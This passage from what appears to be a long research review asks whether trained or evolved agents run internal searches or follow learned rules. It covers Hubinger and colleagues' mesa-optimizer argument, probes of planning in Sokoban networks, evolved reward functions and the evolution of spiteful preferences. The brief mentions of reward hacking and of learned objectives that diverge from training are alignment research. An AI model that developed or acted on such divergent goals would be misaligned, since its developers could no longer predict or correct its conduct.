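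If a varied environment does produce a utility function, that function may not be cooperative. In the simulations, a minority of strongly competitive games made the whole population spiteful, even in games where the players had little effect on each other. A developer who mixed a few strongly competitive games into a mostly harmless training set might get a similar result, particularly if the agents could observe each other's preferences. If they could not, and were matched at random, the theory predicts selfish preferences.

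A developer could test for stored replies by changing the payoffs after training. Suppose an agent has learned to choose 0.75 in the teamwork game, and the developer lowers κ from 0.5 to 0.1. A fixed-action player would still choose 0.75 and receive about 0.244 with a copy of itself. A maximizer with α = 1/3 that understood the change would choose 0.536 and receive 0.277. But an agent with a formula that takes κ as an input could make the same adjustment. The developer would therefore also have to try a different kind of game or examine how the agent computes its choice.

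## Do trained neural networks search for good outcomes or follow learned rules?

A maximizer and a formula can give the same answers, so to tell them apart researchers have to find out what the agent computes. This is hard with a neural network because its weights are unlabeled numbers. Some researchers have used theory to argue when training should produce an internal search, and others have looked for one inside trained networks. Researchers used gradient descent to train all the game-playing networks and language models described below, so the findings apply to evolved agents only indirectly.

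### When an internal search should pay

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good performance requires a certain amount of optimization, which they measure in bits. One bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The training process can do this work in advance by tuning a set of heuristics, or the trained agent can do it while running by searching for a good action. Training a network often uses far more computation than running it, which favours heuristics. An agent can also play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, so search would add nothing. But the best chess and Go programs of 2019 relied on a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought a network without one would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well.

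They use a small model to show why variety matters. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training supplies *P* bits of optimization in total. Producing an agent that can do *x* bits of searching uses up f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the *N* situations. The agent can apply all of its own *x* bits to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore

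(P − f(x))/N + x

Adding a bit of search helps as long as it takes fewer than *N* bits of training. For example, if *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best amount of search is *N*/2.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

Search contributes almost nothing with two kinds of situation and nearly everything with sixty. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. An important one is that the situations have nothing in common. A formula that works in many of them, such as an effort rule that takes κ as an input, would let training cover more situations without search.

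Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour simple agents, and a search can express a complicated policy briefly. A general path-finding program takes less space than a list of every turn through one long maze, so strong pressure for short descriptions might produce an agent that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one. A single utility function saved space in the same way in the games with complexity penalties. A penalty on running time instead favours heuristics prepared during training, because they give faster answers.

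Architecture also affects whether a network learns to search, even among architectures that can implement a search. A recurrent network carries information from one time step to the next, so it has more time for a long computation than a network that starts afresh at every step. It is also hard to arrive at a search through small changes that mostly improve the score, which is how both gradient descent and genetic algorithms work.

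Biological evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues think that this favours compact procedures such as search. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, as do evolution strategies and genetic algorithms that mutate weights, so evolving an artificial agent with these methods does not favour search for the same reason.

### Searching on a fixed budget

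*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, disputes the argument from simplicity. Short programs can be extremely slow. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order. But a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. In the post's example, a network performs 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and has 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Evaluating candidate plans uses some of these resources, which could have gone into better heuristics. The network gains nothing from being describable as a shorter program, so gradient descent may well produce a loose bundle of heuristics.

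The limit on sequential steps is especially tight for planning. If a network needs five steps to work out the result of one move, it can look at most ten moves ahead in 50 steps, because each move starts from the result of the last. A wider network could follow more lines of play at once, but no further ahead.

According to the post, randomized mazes have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search may do better there. The argument also covers only search in the narrow sense of evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Training could still favour a controller that, like a thermostat, compares the current state with a desired one and acts to reduce the difference.

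Much of the discussion under the post was about this definition. One commenter objected that good general search methods rarely work by listing actions and evaluating each, and that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Another expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. The post's author agreed that search is a matter of degree. If so, it is useful to find out which options a network compares and what it predicts about them. Both sides expect networks to search when solving puzzles that change every time and offer few shortcuts, so such puzzles are a good place to look for search.

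### Planning in networks that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks researchers have studied most closely have three recurrent layers and run through them three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. They learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game.

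Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network plans, which they define as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each predict one fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes with only 160 parameters predicted far better from the network's activity than from the board itself, so the network had already computed most of the answer.

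When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and some changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one.

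| Change to the plan | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the longer path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Agent pushes a box the longer way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers where the researchers intervened. These results are good evidence that the plans guide the agent's moves. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans before choosing one is weaker, because in this study it comes mainly from looking at examples.

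Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more computation before an irreversible push, and that training rewards this. The computation budget is fixed for each move but not for the whole level, so a recurrent agent can spread a long search over several harmless moves.

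In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the agent will move off it in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing so for 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

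The weights between path channels extend a route by a square or so at a time, from the box and from the target. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take its place. When two routes for a box compete, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to multiply the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same main components in four other networks that they trained separately.

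Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer. It comes closer to being one than any of the evolved tables, since it builds and compares routes for layouts it has never seen. It is less clear whether it explicitly represents an objective. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. A preference for short routes is therefore part of the agent's as-if utility function but not of anything it uses to rank routes. Predictions based on that preference would usually be right, but they would fail when a longer route connected first.

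Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They cite a 2024 paper in which Jenner and others found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not investigate a wider ability to plan. That fits what Hubinger and colleagues expected about chess, although look-ahead is only one part of a tree search.

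### Partial rules in language models

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), however, reviews several studies in which language models gave correct answers by combining many narrow rules. According to its summary, Nikankin and others (2024) found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, some of which apply only to numbers within a certain range. Lindsey and others (2025) found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly with a rule that Kumar and colleagues paraphrase as "around 40 + around 50 is around 92".

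They describe similar findings about a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It kept track of the board using many local rules. One rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent when a player had just moved to A4 and there were already pieces on B4 and C4. A rule like this resembles an entry in one of the evolved prisoner's dilemma tables, because it covers one pattern and doesn't apply to similar patterns elsewhere.

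Such fragmentation can show up in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. Three trials per question are very few, and the wrong answers could have a cause other than separate procedures for adding. GPT-4 gets both questions right, which could mean either that it has a single procedure for adding or that it has enough separate ones to cover both cases.

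Gradient descent doesn't always stop at partial rules. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It answered 99 per cent of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it had not seen. In between, regular patterns gradually formed inside the network. What it had learned after 1,000 steps was much closer to memorized answers than to the general method it eventually learned.

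The findings about arithmetic and Othello show that a model can score highly using a patchwork of special-case rules, and that gaps in the patchwork may stay hidden until someone tests a case it doesn't cover. They don't show that language models avoid search when choosing an action. A sum has one right answer, so there are no outcomes to rank, and a general method for adding is as much a rule as a patchwork is.

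### Evolved networks that draw pictures

The most detailed comparison of evolved and gradient-trained networks uses networks that generate images. Picbreeder was a website where people bred images, each produced by a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by changing the parent networks' weights and adding neurons and connections. Visitors could follow whatever interested them, and Kumar and colleagues call such a search, which has no fixed target, *open-ended*.

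Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that drew a skull and converted it into a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same form by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the output layer, so it has in effect learned the two halves of the face separately.

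Changing single weights shows the same difference. In the evolved network, changing some weights opens the skull's mouth or closes one eye and leaves the rest intact, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but published the complete set. They report the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that this order depends more on Picbreeder's open-ended search than on the evolutionary algorithm. They mention a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were also less orderly. Most evolutionary training of agents uses a fixed fitness score, so it has more in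 common with the 2011 experiment than with Picbreeder.

The people who chose the images may also have contributed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the visitors. One skull from that experiment had a less fractured internal structure than the gradient-trained skull, but no part of that structure corresponded neatly to a feature such as the mouth.

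Architecture has a large effect even when the training algorithm stays the same. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave its weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the internal features became symmetric, but training never recovered the original solution. They also measured the share of weights they could disturb while an AI model still recognised the object. This share peaked at a particular number of layers for each image and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks. It also depended on which connections they removed, not only on how many.

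The training objective can also help. Sheppard and colleagues added a second network to compress the first network's internal activity and rewarded the first network for being easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced a butterfly network with much more regular features than usual.

These differences affect what happens when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used gradient descent to retrain networks on one part of an image, such as the mouth of the skull, and measured damage to the rest. They alternated between the changed image and the original for 30 cycles. In all four tasks where the change suited the evolved network's structure, that network preserved the rest of the image better than the gradient-trained ones. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side, every network forgot a lot. Gradient-trained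 networks that had also learned to imitate the evolved network's internal structure fell between it and the other gradient-trained networks, which suggests that the structure protects against forgetting, rather than the network's evolutionary origin.

This is consistent with reports that language models forget more when fine-tuned with an evolution strategy. Lehman and Stanley built their networks with evolution and retrained them with gradient descent, whereas the language-model experiments used gradient descent first and evolution second.

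### Do evolution strategies find sturdier solutions?

Because evolution strategies follow a smoothed score, they should favour networks that tolerate small changes to their weights. Near a peak, this average over slightly perturbed copies is approximately

score at the peak + (σ²/2) × total curvature

Here σ is the noise scale, and the total curvature, which is negative at a peak, measures how sharply the score falls around it. If one solution scores 10 with a total curvature of −400, and another scores 9 with a total curvature of −40, then with σ = 0.1 their average scores under the noise are 8 and 8.8. An evolution strategy would therefore favor the second, while gradient descent on the plain score would favor the first if it could reach both.

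The reward-hacking experiments are consistent with this reasoning but did not test it directly. A direct test would add equal noise to finished networks from both methods and compare how much their scores fall. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation for a large language model, because most changes to its weights barely affect the score, whichever method trained it last.

Tolerance of this kind is also weak evidence about how an agent chooses or what it will do in a new game. The smoothing protects against small changes to the agent, not to its surroundings.

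### Training method, task and architecture

On this evidence, whether a network searches depends more on the task and the architecture than on the training method. Gradient descent produced a route-finding search in Sokoban and patchworks of rules in language models. A Sokoban agent faces a new layout in every level and has a memory in which to build a plan, while adding numbers requires no plan. The Picbreeder results show that the training method can affect how neatly a network's internal representations are organised. But the evolved networks also differed from the others because people selected them, they had no fixed target, and they started small and grew, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evolutionary algorithm itself contributed. A picture-drawing network also doesn't choose between outcomes, so even a perfectly tidy one is no evidence of a utility function.

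None of these studies trains the same network on the same decision task with both methods and then examines its internal computations. Sokoban would suit this comparison because the probes and interventions already exist. Researchers could train one group of recurrent networks with gradient descent and another with an evolution strategy until both solved the same share of levels, and look for path channels in each. If both groups had them, the task and architecture would explain the search. If only the gradient-trained group did, evolved agents would need separate study even when their scores matched. Repeating the experiment with a small, fixed set of levels would also test whether training on varied levels favours search, as Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts.

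## Can evolution give agents preferences of their own?

The Sokoban networks learned from a reward that researchers had written by hand, but evolution can also shape what an agent finds rewarding. The agent then learns during its lifetime how to get that reward. Such an agent falls between a rule-follower and a utility maximizer. It inherits its reward, which can differ from fitness, but learns its replies, and it need not compare outcomes before it acts.

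### Rewards that differ from fitness

Ackley and Littman (1991) built an early version of this scheme. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) summarises how it works. Evolution sets the starting weights of two neural networks in each agent. The action network chooses the agent's moves and changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network guides that learning and stays fixed throughout the agent's life.

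*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the idea exactly, for a learning agent, a range of environments and a fitness function F. When the agent learns from a reward function r, its history h is everything that happens to it in its lifetime. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest average F(h) over the environments. It does not have to resemble F.

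In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. One corner has food and another has water, and which corners these are varies between lifetimes. Fitness rises by one on each step when the agent isn't hungry, and a meal lasts for only one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave these rewards:

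| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers its reward by a further 0.04, although fitness doesn't count thirst. Reward functions that ignored thirst did worse. So did those that made relief from thirst too rewarding, because the agents then didn't eat often enough. The dislike of thirst reflects something true in every environment, while each agent has to learn for itself where the water is. Robson and Robalino's foraging animal combines inherited and local knowledge in the same way.

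Another experiment put food in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so agents practised before food appeared and were ready when it did. An observer might call this early behaviour curiosity. Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every candidate on a coarse grid, so their results show which rewards work best but not that an evolutionary algorithm would find them.

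*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth* (2024) describes a simulation in which rewards did evolve. When food was scarcer and moved from time to time, the rewards for movement evolved to be smaller. Too much food stopped evolution. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Similarly, in Axelrod's strings of letters, the replies that hardly affected the score differed from run to run.

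### Social rewards in two group games

An evolved reward can also depend on how other agents are doing. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this in two five-player games. Each game is played on a grid for 1,000 steps, and players get one point for each apple they pick.

In *Cleanup*, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Cleaning earns nothing and keeps a player away from the apples. No apples grow at the start, so somebody has to clean first. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they never grow back in an area that players have picked bare. Players in both games can fine each other. A fine takes one point from the player who imposes it and 50 from the target.

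Each agent learned from its own points plus an evolved social reward *u*. A network with two hidden nodes calculated *u* from a list *f* of the five players' recent earnings:

u = v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Evolution set the weights w₁, w₂, v₁ and v₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Players rarely pick apples at the same moment, so the list holds smoothed earnings rather than points from a single step. Each step multiplies a player's entry by 0.975 and adds the new points. An apple therefore counts for about half its original value after 27 steps and 8 per cent after 100.

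In an invented example, an agent's social reward rises as its partners do better, but only up to a point, and then falls. Both nodes add up the entries of the other four players. The constants are b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −12, and the outer weights are v₁ = 0.05 and v₂ = −0.1. If the other players' entries total 10, the agent receives a social reward of 0.5. The reward drops to 0.2 at a total of 20 and to −0.3 at 30.

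Wang and colleagues trained 50 agents with population-based training. Gradient steps trained the policy, the network that chooses moves. Selection acted on training settings such as the learning rate and on the weights of the social reward. The researchers compared random groups with groups of similarly cooperative agents. To form the similar groups, they ranked agents by how long they had recently spent cleaning or, in Harvest, by how far their scores fell below the group's average. Biologists call it *assortment* when similar agents meet more often than by chance.

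| Social reward | Groups | Total score of the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Similar agents together | The same |
| Each agent has its own, selected on that agent's score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected on that agent's score | Similar agents together | Very high |
| All five players share one, selected on the group's total score | Random | As high as with similar agents together |

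A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The shared rewards also did about as well as an aversion to inequality that some of the same researchers had earlier helped design by hand.

### Why the level of selection matters

Suppose each player who cleans adds 20 apples, which all five players share equally, but gives up 10 apples it could have picked. If everyone cleans, each player is 10 apples better off than if nobody does. If one player stops cleaning, it is 16 apples better off than if nobody cleaned, while the other four are only 6 better off. Selection on individual scores then copies the reward function of the player who stopped, even though the group's total gain has fallen from 50 to 40. The same happens in every randomly formed group, so rewards that encourage cleaning disappear.

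When all five players share a reward function, no free rider within the group has a different reward function that could spread. Selection on the group's total favours a reward function that gets everyone to clean over one that gets nobody to clean, because the first is credited with 50 apples and the second with none. Grouping similar agents together has much the same effect, because agents that clean then mostly benefit others that clean.

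Grouping alone was not enough, probably because the agents learned only from their own points. Cleaning brought them no points directly, so learning steered them away from it whoever their partners were. A social reward solves this by rewarding an agent for a partner's apples soon after the cleaning that helped them grow. Wang and colleagues describe this as turning a long-term benefit to the group into a short-term reward for the individual.

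Policies still competed on individual scores, even when the players shared a reward. This competition should have favoured policies that left the cleaning to others, but learning from the shared reward evidently outweighed it. The arrangement also depends on the developer giving all five players the same reward function. If agents could replace their own copy of the function, selection between individuals would return.

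The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two outer weights was close to zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents simply found other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both outer weights were large, with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from picking too many apples. The inner weights were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Partners changed at random, so there was little selection for treating any one of them differently.

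These agents had exact information about each other's earnings, which real agents often lack. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise and deception in later work. When they replaced past earnings with each agent's estimate of its future earnings, the results were generally worse and less stable.

An agent's policy, not its evolved reward, chooses its moves. The policy is a network with a memory that learned by trial and error. The agent also estimates future reward, but training uses these estimates to judge moves it has already made. No part of the design compares the outcomes of possible next moves. The policy might have learned to make such a comparison during training, but Wang and colleagues examined only the weights of the reward network.

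### Rational agents with evolved altruism

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, study agents that do compare outcomes. Their model belongs to the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent inherits a number δ (delta) between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff

Both players know each other's δ and play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they value it, but how much they reproduce depends only on the real payoffs.

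Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the usual points, except that mutual cooperation gives each player R. An agent will cooperate with a cooperator if δ is greater than (5 − R)/5, and defect against a defector if δ is less than 1/5. With the usual R = 3, δ would have to be both above 0.4 and below 0.2, so no agent can reciprocate, and defectors take over. With R = 4.5, any δ between 0.1 and 0.2 meets both conditions and produces a *conditional cooperator*.

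The table shows the row player's average real payoffs, calculated from the model for R = 4.5. The conditional cooperators have δ = 0.15.

| | Meets a defector | Meets a conditional cooperator | Meets an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 2.625 | 4.5 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

No type dominates the population for long. Defectors invade unconditional cooperators because a defector scores 5 against a cooperator, while another cooperator would score 4.5. Conditional cooperators invade defectors because the two types score equally against each other, but conditional cooperators score more among themselves than defectors do. Unconditional cooperators then invade conditional cooperators, and the cycle starts again. Salahshour and Couzin's simulations of 10,000 agents, all selfish at first, show this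 cycle when R is above 4. How a randomly chosen agent treats a partner therefore depends on the stage of the cycle.

The score of 2.625 comes from two conditional cooperators failing to coordinate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them. In the model, each agent chooses at random in such cases, and with δ = 0.15 each cooperates half the time. Two identical agents that know each other's preferences exactly therefore both cooperate in only a quarter of their meetings. If they always chose the equilibrium that was better for both, they would cooperate every time. To predict how an agent will treat a copy of itself, an observer therefore needs to know how it chooses between equilibria as well as its full utility function.

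The model depends heavily on players seeing each other's δ. Salahshour and Couzin suggest that reputation or visible signals could provide this information in small groups. The proofs that Alger reviews predict selfishness when players lack this information and meet at random.

### An agent that infers its partner's preferences

An agent can also infer a partner's preferences from what the partner does. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces such an agent, the *Bayesian Reciprocator*. Its utility is its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This probability starts at one half, and the agent updates it after every move using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

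Suppose two of these agents, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. Giving has a utility of −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 at the start, so both intend to give. They know that a partner could also be selfish or altruistic, each with probability one quarter, and that players make the wrong move 2.5 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if Bob keeps his point by mistake.

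| Move | Probability the other player now gives to the mover being a Bayesian Reciprocator | The other player's utility from giving |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps by mistake | 5% | −0.85 |
| Alice keeps in reply | 66% | 0.98 |
| Bob gives | 50% | 0.5 |

Bob doesn't take Alice's refusal as a sign of selfishness, because he knows that a Bayesian Reciprocator would also have refused after his mistake. He gives on his next turn, and this restores Alice's original estimate, so she gives too. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would both have kept their points until another mistake occurred.

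Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in randomly generated games, where the number of options and their costs and benefits changed each time. A fixed table of replies can't cover such games. In a population of ten that included selfish and altruistic players, the agent became the most common type if each pair played at least three games together. It also succeeded when pairs met only once, if enough other players could watch. But if observers misread 7.5 per cent or more of the moves, selfish players won.

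They also tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the iterated prisoner's dilemma alongside tit for tat, unconditional defectors and other fixed rules. Without it, the most successful cooperative rule depended on whether players moved at the same time or took turns. When it was included, it became the most common player in both versions under nearly all the conditions tested, and cooperation survived with more mistakes and smaller benefits.

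This is a fairer contest between fixed rules and partner-modelling than the tournament of 176 strategies, because both kinds of player competed for places in one population. But the Bayesian Reciprocator had the advantage that its list of possible partners included every type in the contest, and the extra computing it needed did not reduce its fitness. People wrote its utility function, and selection only determined how common it became. The results therefore show that such preferences can survive selection, but not that mutation would produce them.

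The Bayesian Reciprocator is generous only to its own kind. If it became certain that a partner was an unconditional altruist, it would give that partner's payoff no weight and accept no loss to help it. In private games it takes a long time to tell altruists from its own kind, so it may treat altruists well at first. It identifies altruists faster when it can watch them help players known to be selfish. An observer who saw only its early games could easily mistake it for an altruist.

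### Is an evolved reward enough to predict conduct?

In the models of Salahshour and Couzin and of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, agents use their preferences to choose each move. If an agent uses an evolved reward only to learn, its behavior also depends on how the learning went. This matters in Dridi and Akçay's model, where animals inherit four reward values, one for each outcome of a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Two learners can settle into always repeating one outcome only if both find it rewarding.

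In the simulations, one common type of individual finds every outcome rewarding except being exploited. Two such individuals can settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If both happen to cooperate in the first few rounds, the reward makes each cooperate more often, and if both happen to defect, defection is reinforced in the same way. The learning rate shrinks over time, so the early rounds have the most influence. An observer who knew all eight inherited values could list the outcomes that might last, but no general formula gives the chance of each.

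Concern for others doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation either. In another set of simulations, Dridi and Akçay let the reward depend directly on both players' payoffs. When the benefit of cooperating was large enough compared with the payoff given up, individuals evolved to find the partner's payoff rewarding. Mutual defection became rarer, but mutual cooperation did not become more common. More pairs settled into one player cooperating while the other defected. These individuals found all four outcomes rewarding, so learning could stop at any of them.

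The game alone isn't enough to tell which reward will evolve. When the four values evolved freely, the population kept moving between kinds of reward, six of which each accounted for more than a tenth of the time. One of these was purely selfish and took up about 15 to 20 per cent of the time, however valuable cooperation was. When pairs played only ten rounds, the selfish kind became the most common, because the others had too little time to learn to defect against it.

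An agent may also have learned very little about parts of its environment. In the food and water experiment, Singh and colleagues found that an agent's learned moves made sense along the route between food and water but were mostly random in the half of the grid it rarely visited, even though its reward was the same everywhere. An observer who knew that the agent disliked thirst would still predict its moves badly if it were placed in an unfamiliar corner.

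When agents evolve together, the reward can keep changing. Abrantes and colleagues point out that each agent's fitness then depends on what the others do, so a reward that suits one generation may not suit the next, and the process has no clear point at which to settle. They avoid the problem by writing a fixed reward that tracks the survival and copying of an agent's genes, which they say is possible only in a simulation.

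A developer who wants to predict an agent from its evolved reward needs to know whether the agent is still learning. If it is, the reward shows which behaviour its experience will strengthen, and an agent with a social reward might slowly adapt to partners it has never met. If the developer has frozen the agent's policy, the reward can no longer correct its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' design, the policy also takes the latest social reward as an input, so the reward could still affect a frozen agent's next move, but only in the way the policy had learned to respond to it.

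## How do the selection rule and the population shape cooperation?

In randomly formed groups, Wang and colleagues' agents learned to clean only when selection was based on the group's total score, even though the game stayed the same. Population size and the measure of success used for selection can make a similar difference.

### Harming others in a small population

An agent can improve its standing by earning more or by making its rivals earn less. In a very large population, lowering rivals' earnings doesn't help, because an agent meets only a tiny share of them. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) extended the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to populations of limited size, with the usual definition as a special case. He found that a stable player in such a population is "spiteful", meaning that it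 acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

In biology, an individual is spiteful if it harms itself in order to harm another individual more, according to *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*. Suppose that each of *N* agents meets every other agent once, and that an agent can do something in each meeting that costs it 1 point and its partner *c* points. If only one agent does this, it loses N − 1 points, one for each partner. Each of the others meets it once and loses *c*. The harmful agent therefore finishes ahead of the others if

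c > N − 1

The act has to make the partner lose more than 4 points when there are 5 agents, and more than 499 when there are 500.

If there are five agents and *c* is 6, the harmful agent loses 4 points and the others lose 6 each, so selection favours the harmful one. Its lead stays the same as harmful agents become more common. When there are *k* harmful agents, each loses N − 1 points through its own acts and c(k − 1) through those of the other harmful agents, while a harmless agent loses ck. The difference is c − (N − 1), because an agent never meets itself and a harmful agent therefore has one fewer harmful partner than a harmless agent. The act can therefore spread to all five agents, each of which then loses 28 points.

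In a population of N, an agent's lead over the average of the others is its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times the sum of their payoffs. Selection therefore favours agents that behave as if they gave every other agent's payoff a weight of −1/(N − 1). The weight is −0.25 in a population of five and about −0.002 in a population of 500. With only two agents it is −1, so a rival's loss is as good for an agent as an equal gain of its own. This utility function describes only behaviour, so an agent that simply repeats a harmful action would fit it. Spite helps an agent here even if its partner notices nothing, whereas in the lake game it helped because the partner saw it and cut back its fishing.

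Economists have applied Schaffer's definition to mathematical models of conflict. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* models players who pay to enter a contest and then spend effort on winning it. Under finite-population stability, players enter more often and spend more effort than in a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) models small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, that can fight or accept a peaceful division of resources. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some divisions that players in a Nash equilibrium would accept.

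### Defectors in populations of two and three

This arithmetic can be checked against results from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) had every pair of 164 strategies from the Axelrod library compete in populations of 2 to 14 players. They used a *Moran process*, in which all the players meet in each step. One player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total score, then produces a copy that replaces a player chosen at random. There was no mutation, so one of the two strategies always took over eventually.

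In populations of two, unconditional defection was the second most successful of the 164 strategies. It took over the population 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. It did much worse as a single invader in larger populations, ranking 43rd with three players, 80th with four and 101st with fourteen.

A match of 200 rounds against tit for tat shows why. The defector scores 204 points and tit for tat 199, so the defector is ahead in a population of two. If a second tit-for-tat player joins, the defector scores 408 points over its two matches. Each tit-for-tat player scores 199 against the defector and 600 against the other tit-for-tat player, for a total of 799, so the defector is behind. Compared with playing tit for tat, defecting lowers the defector's own score by 396 points per match and its partner's by 401. The partner therefore loses about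 1.01 points for each point the defector loses, which is just above the limit of 1 for two players and well below the limit of 2 for three.

### Which training schemes make harm pay

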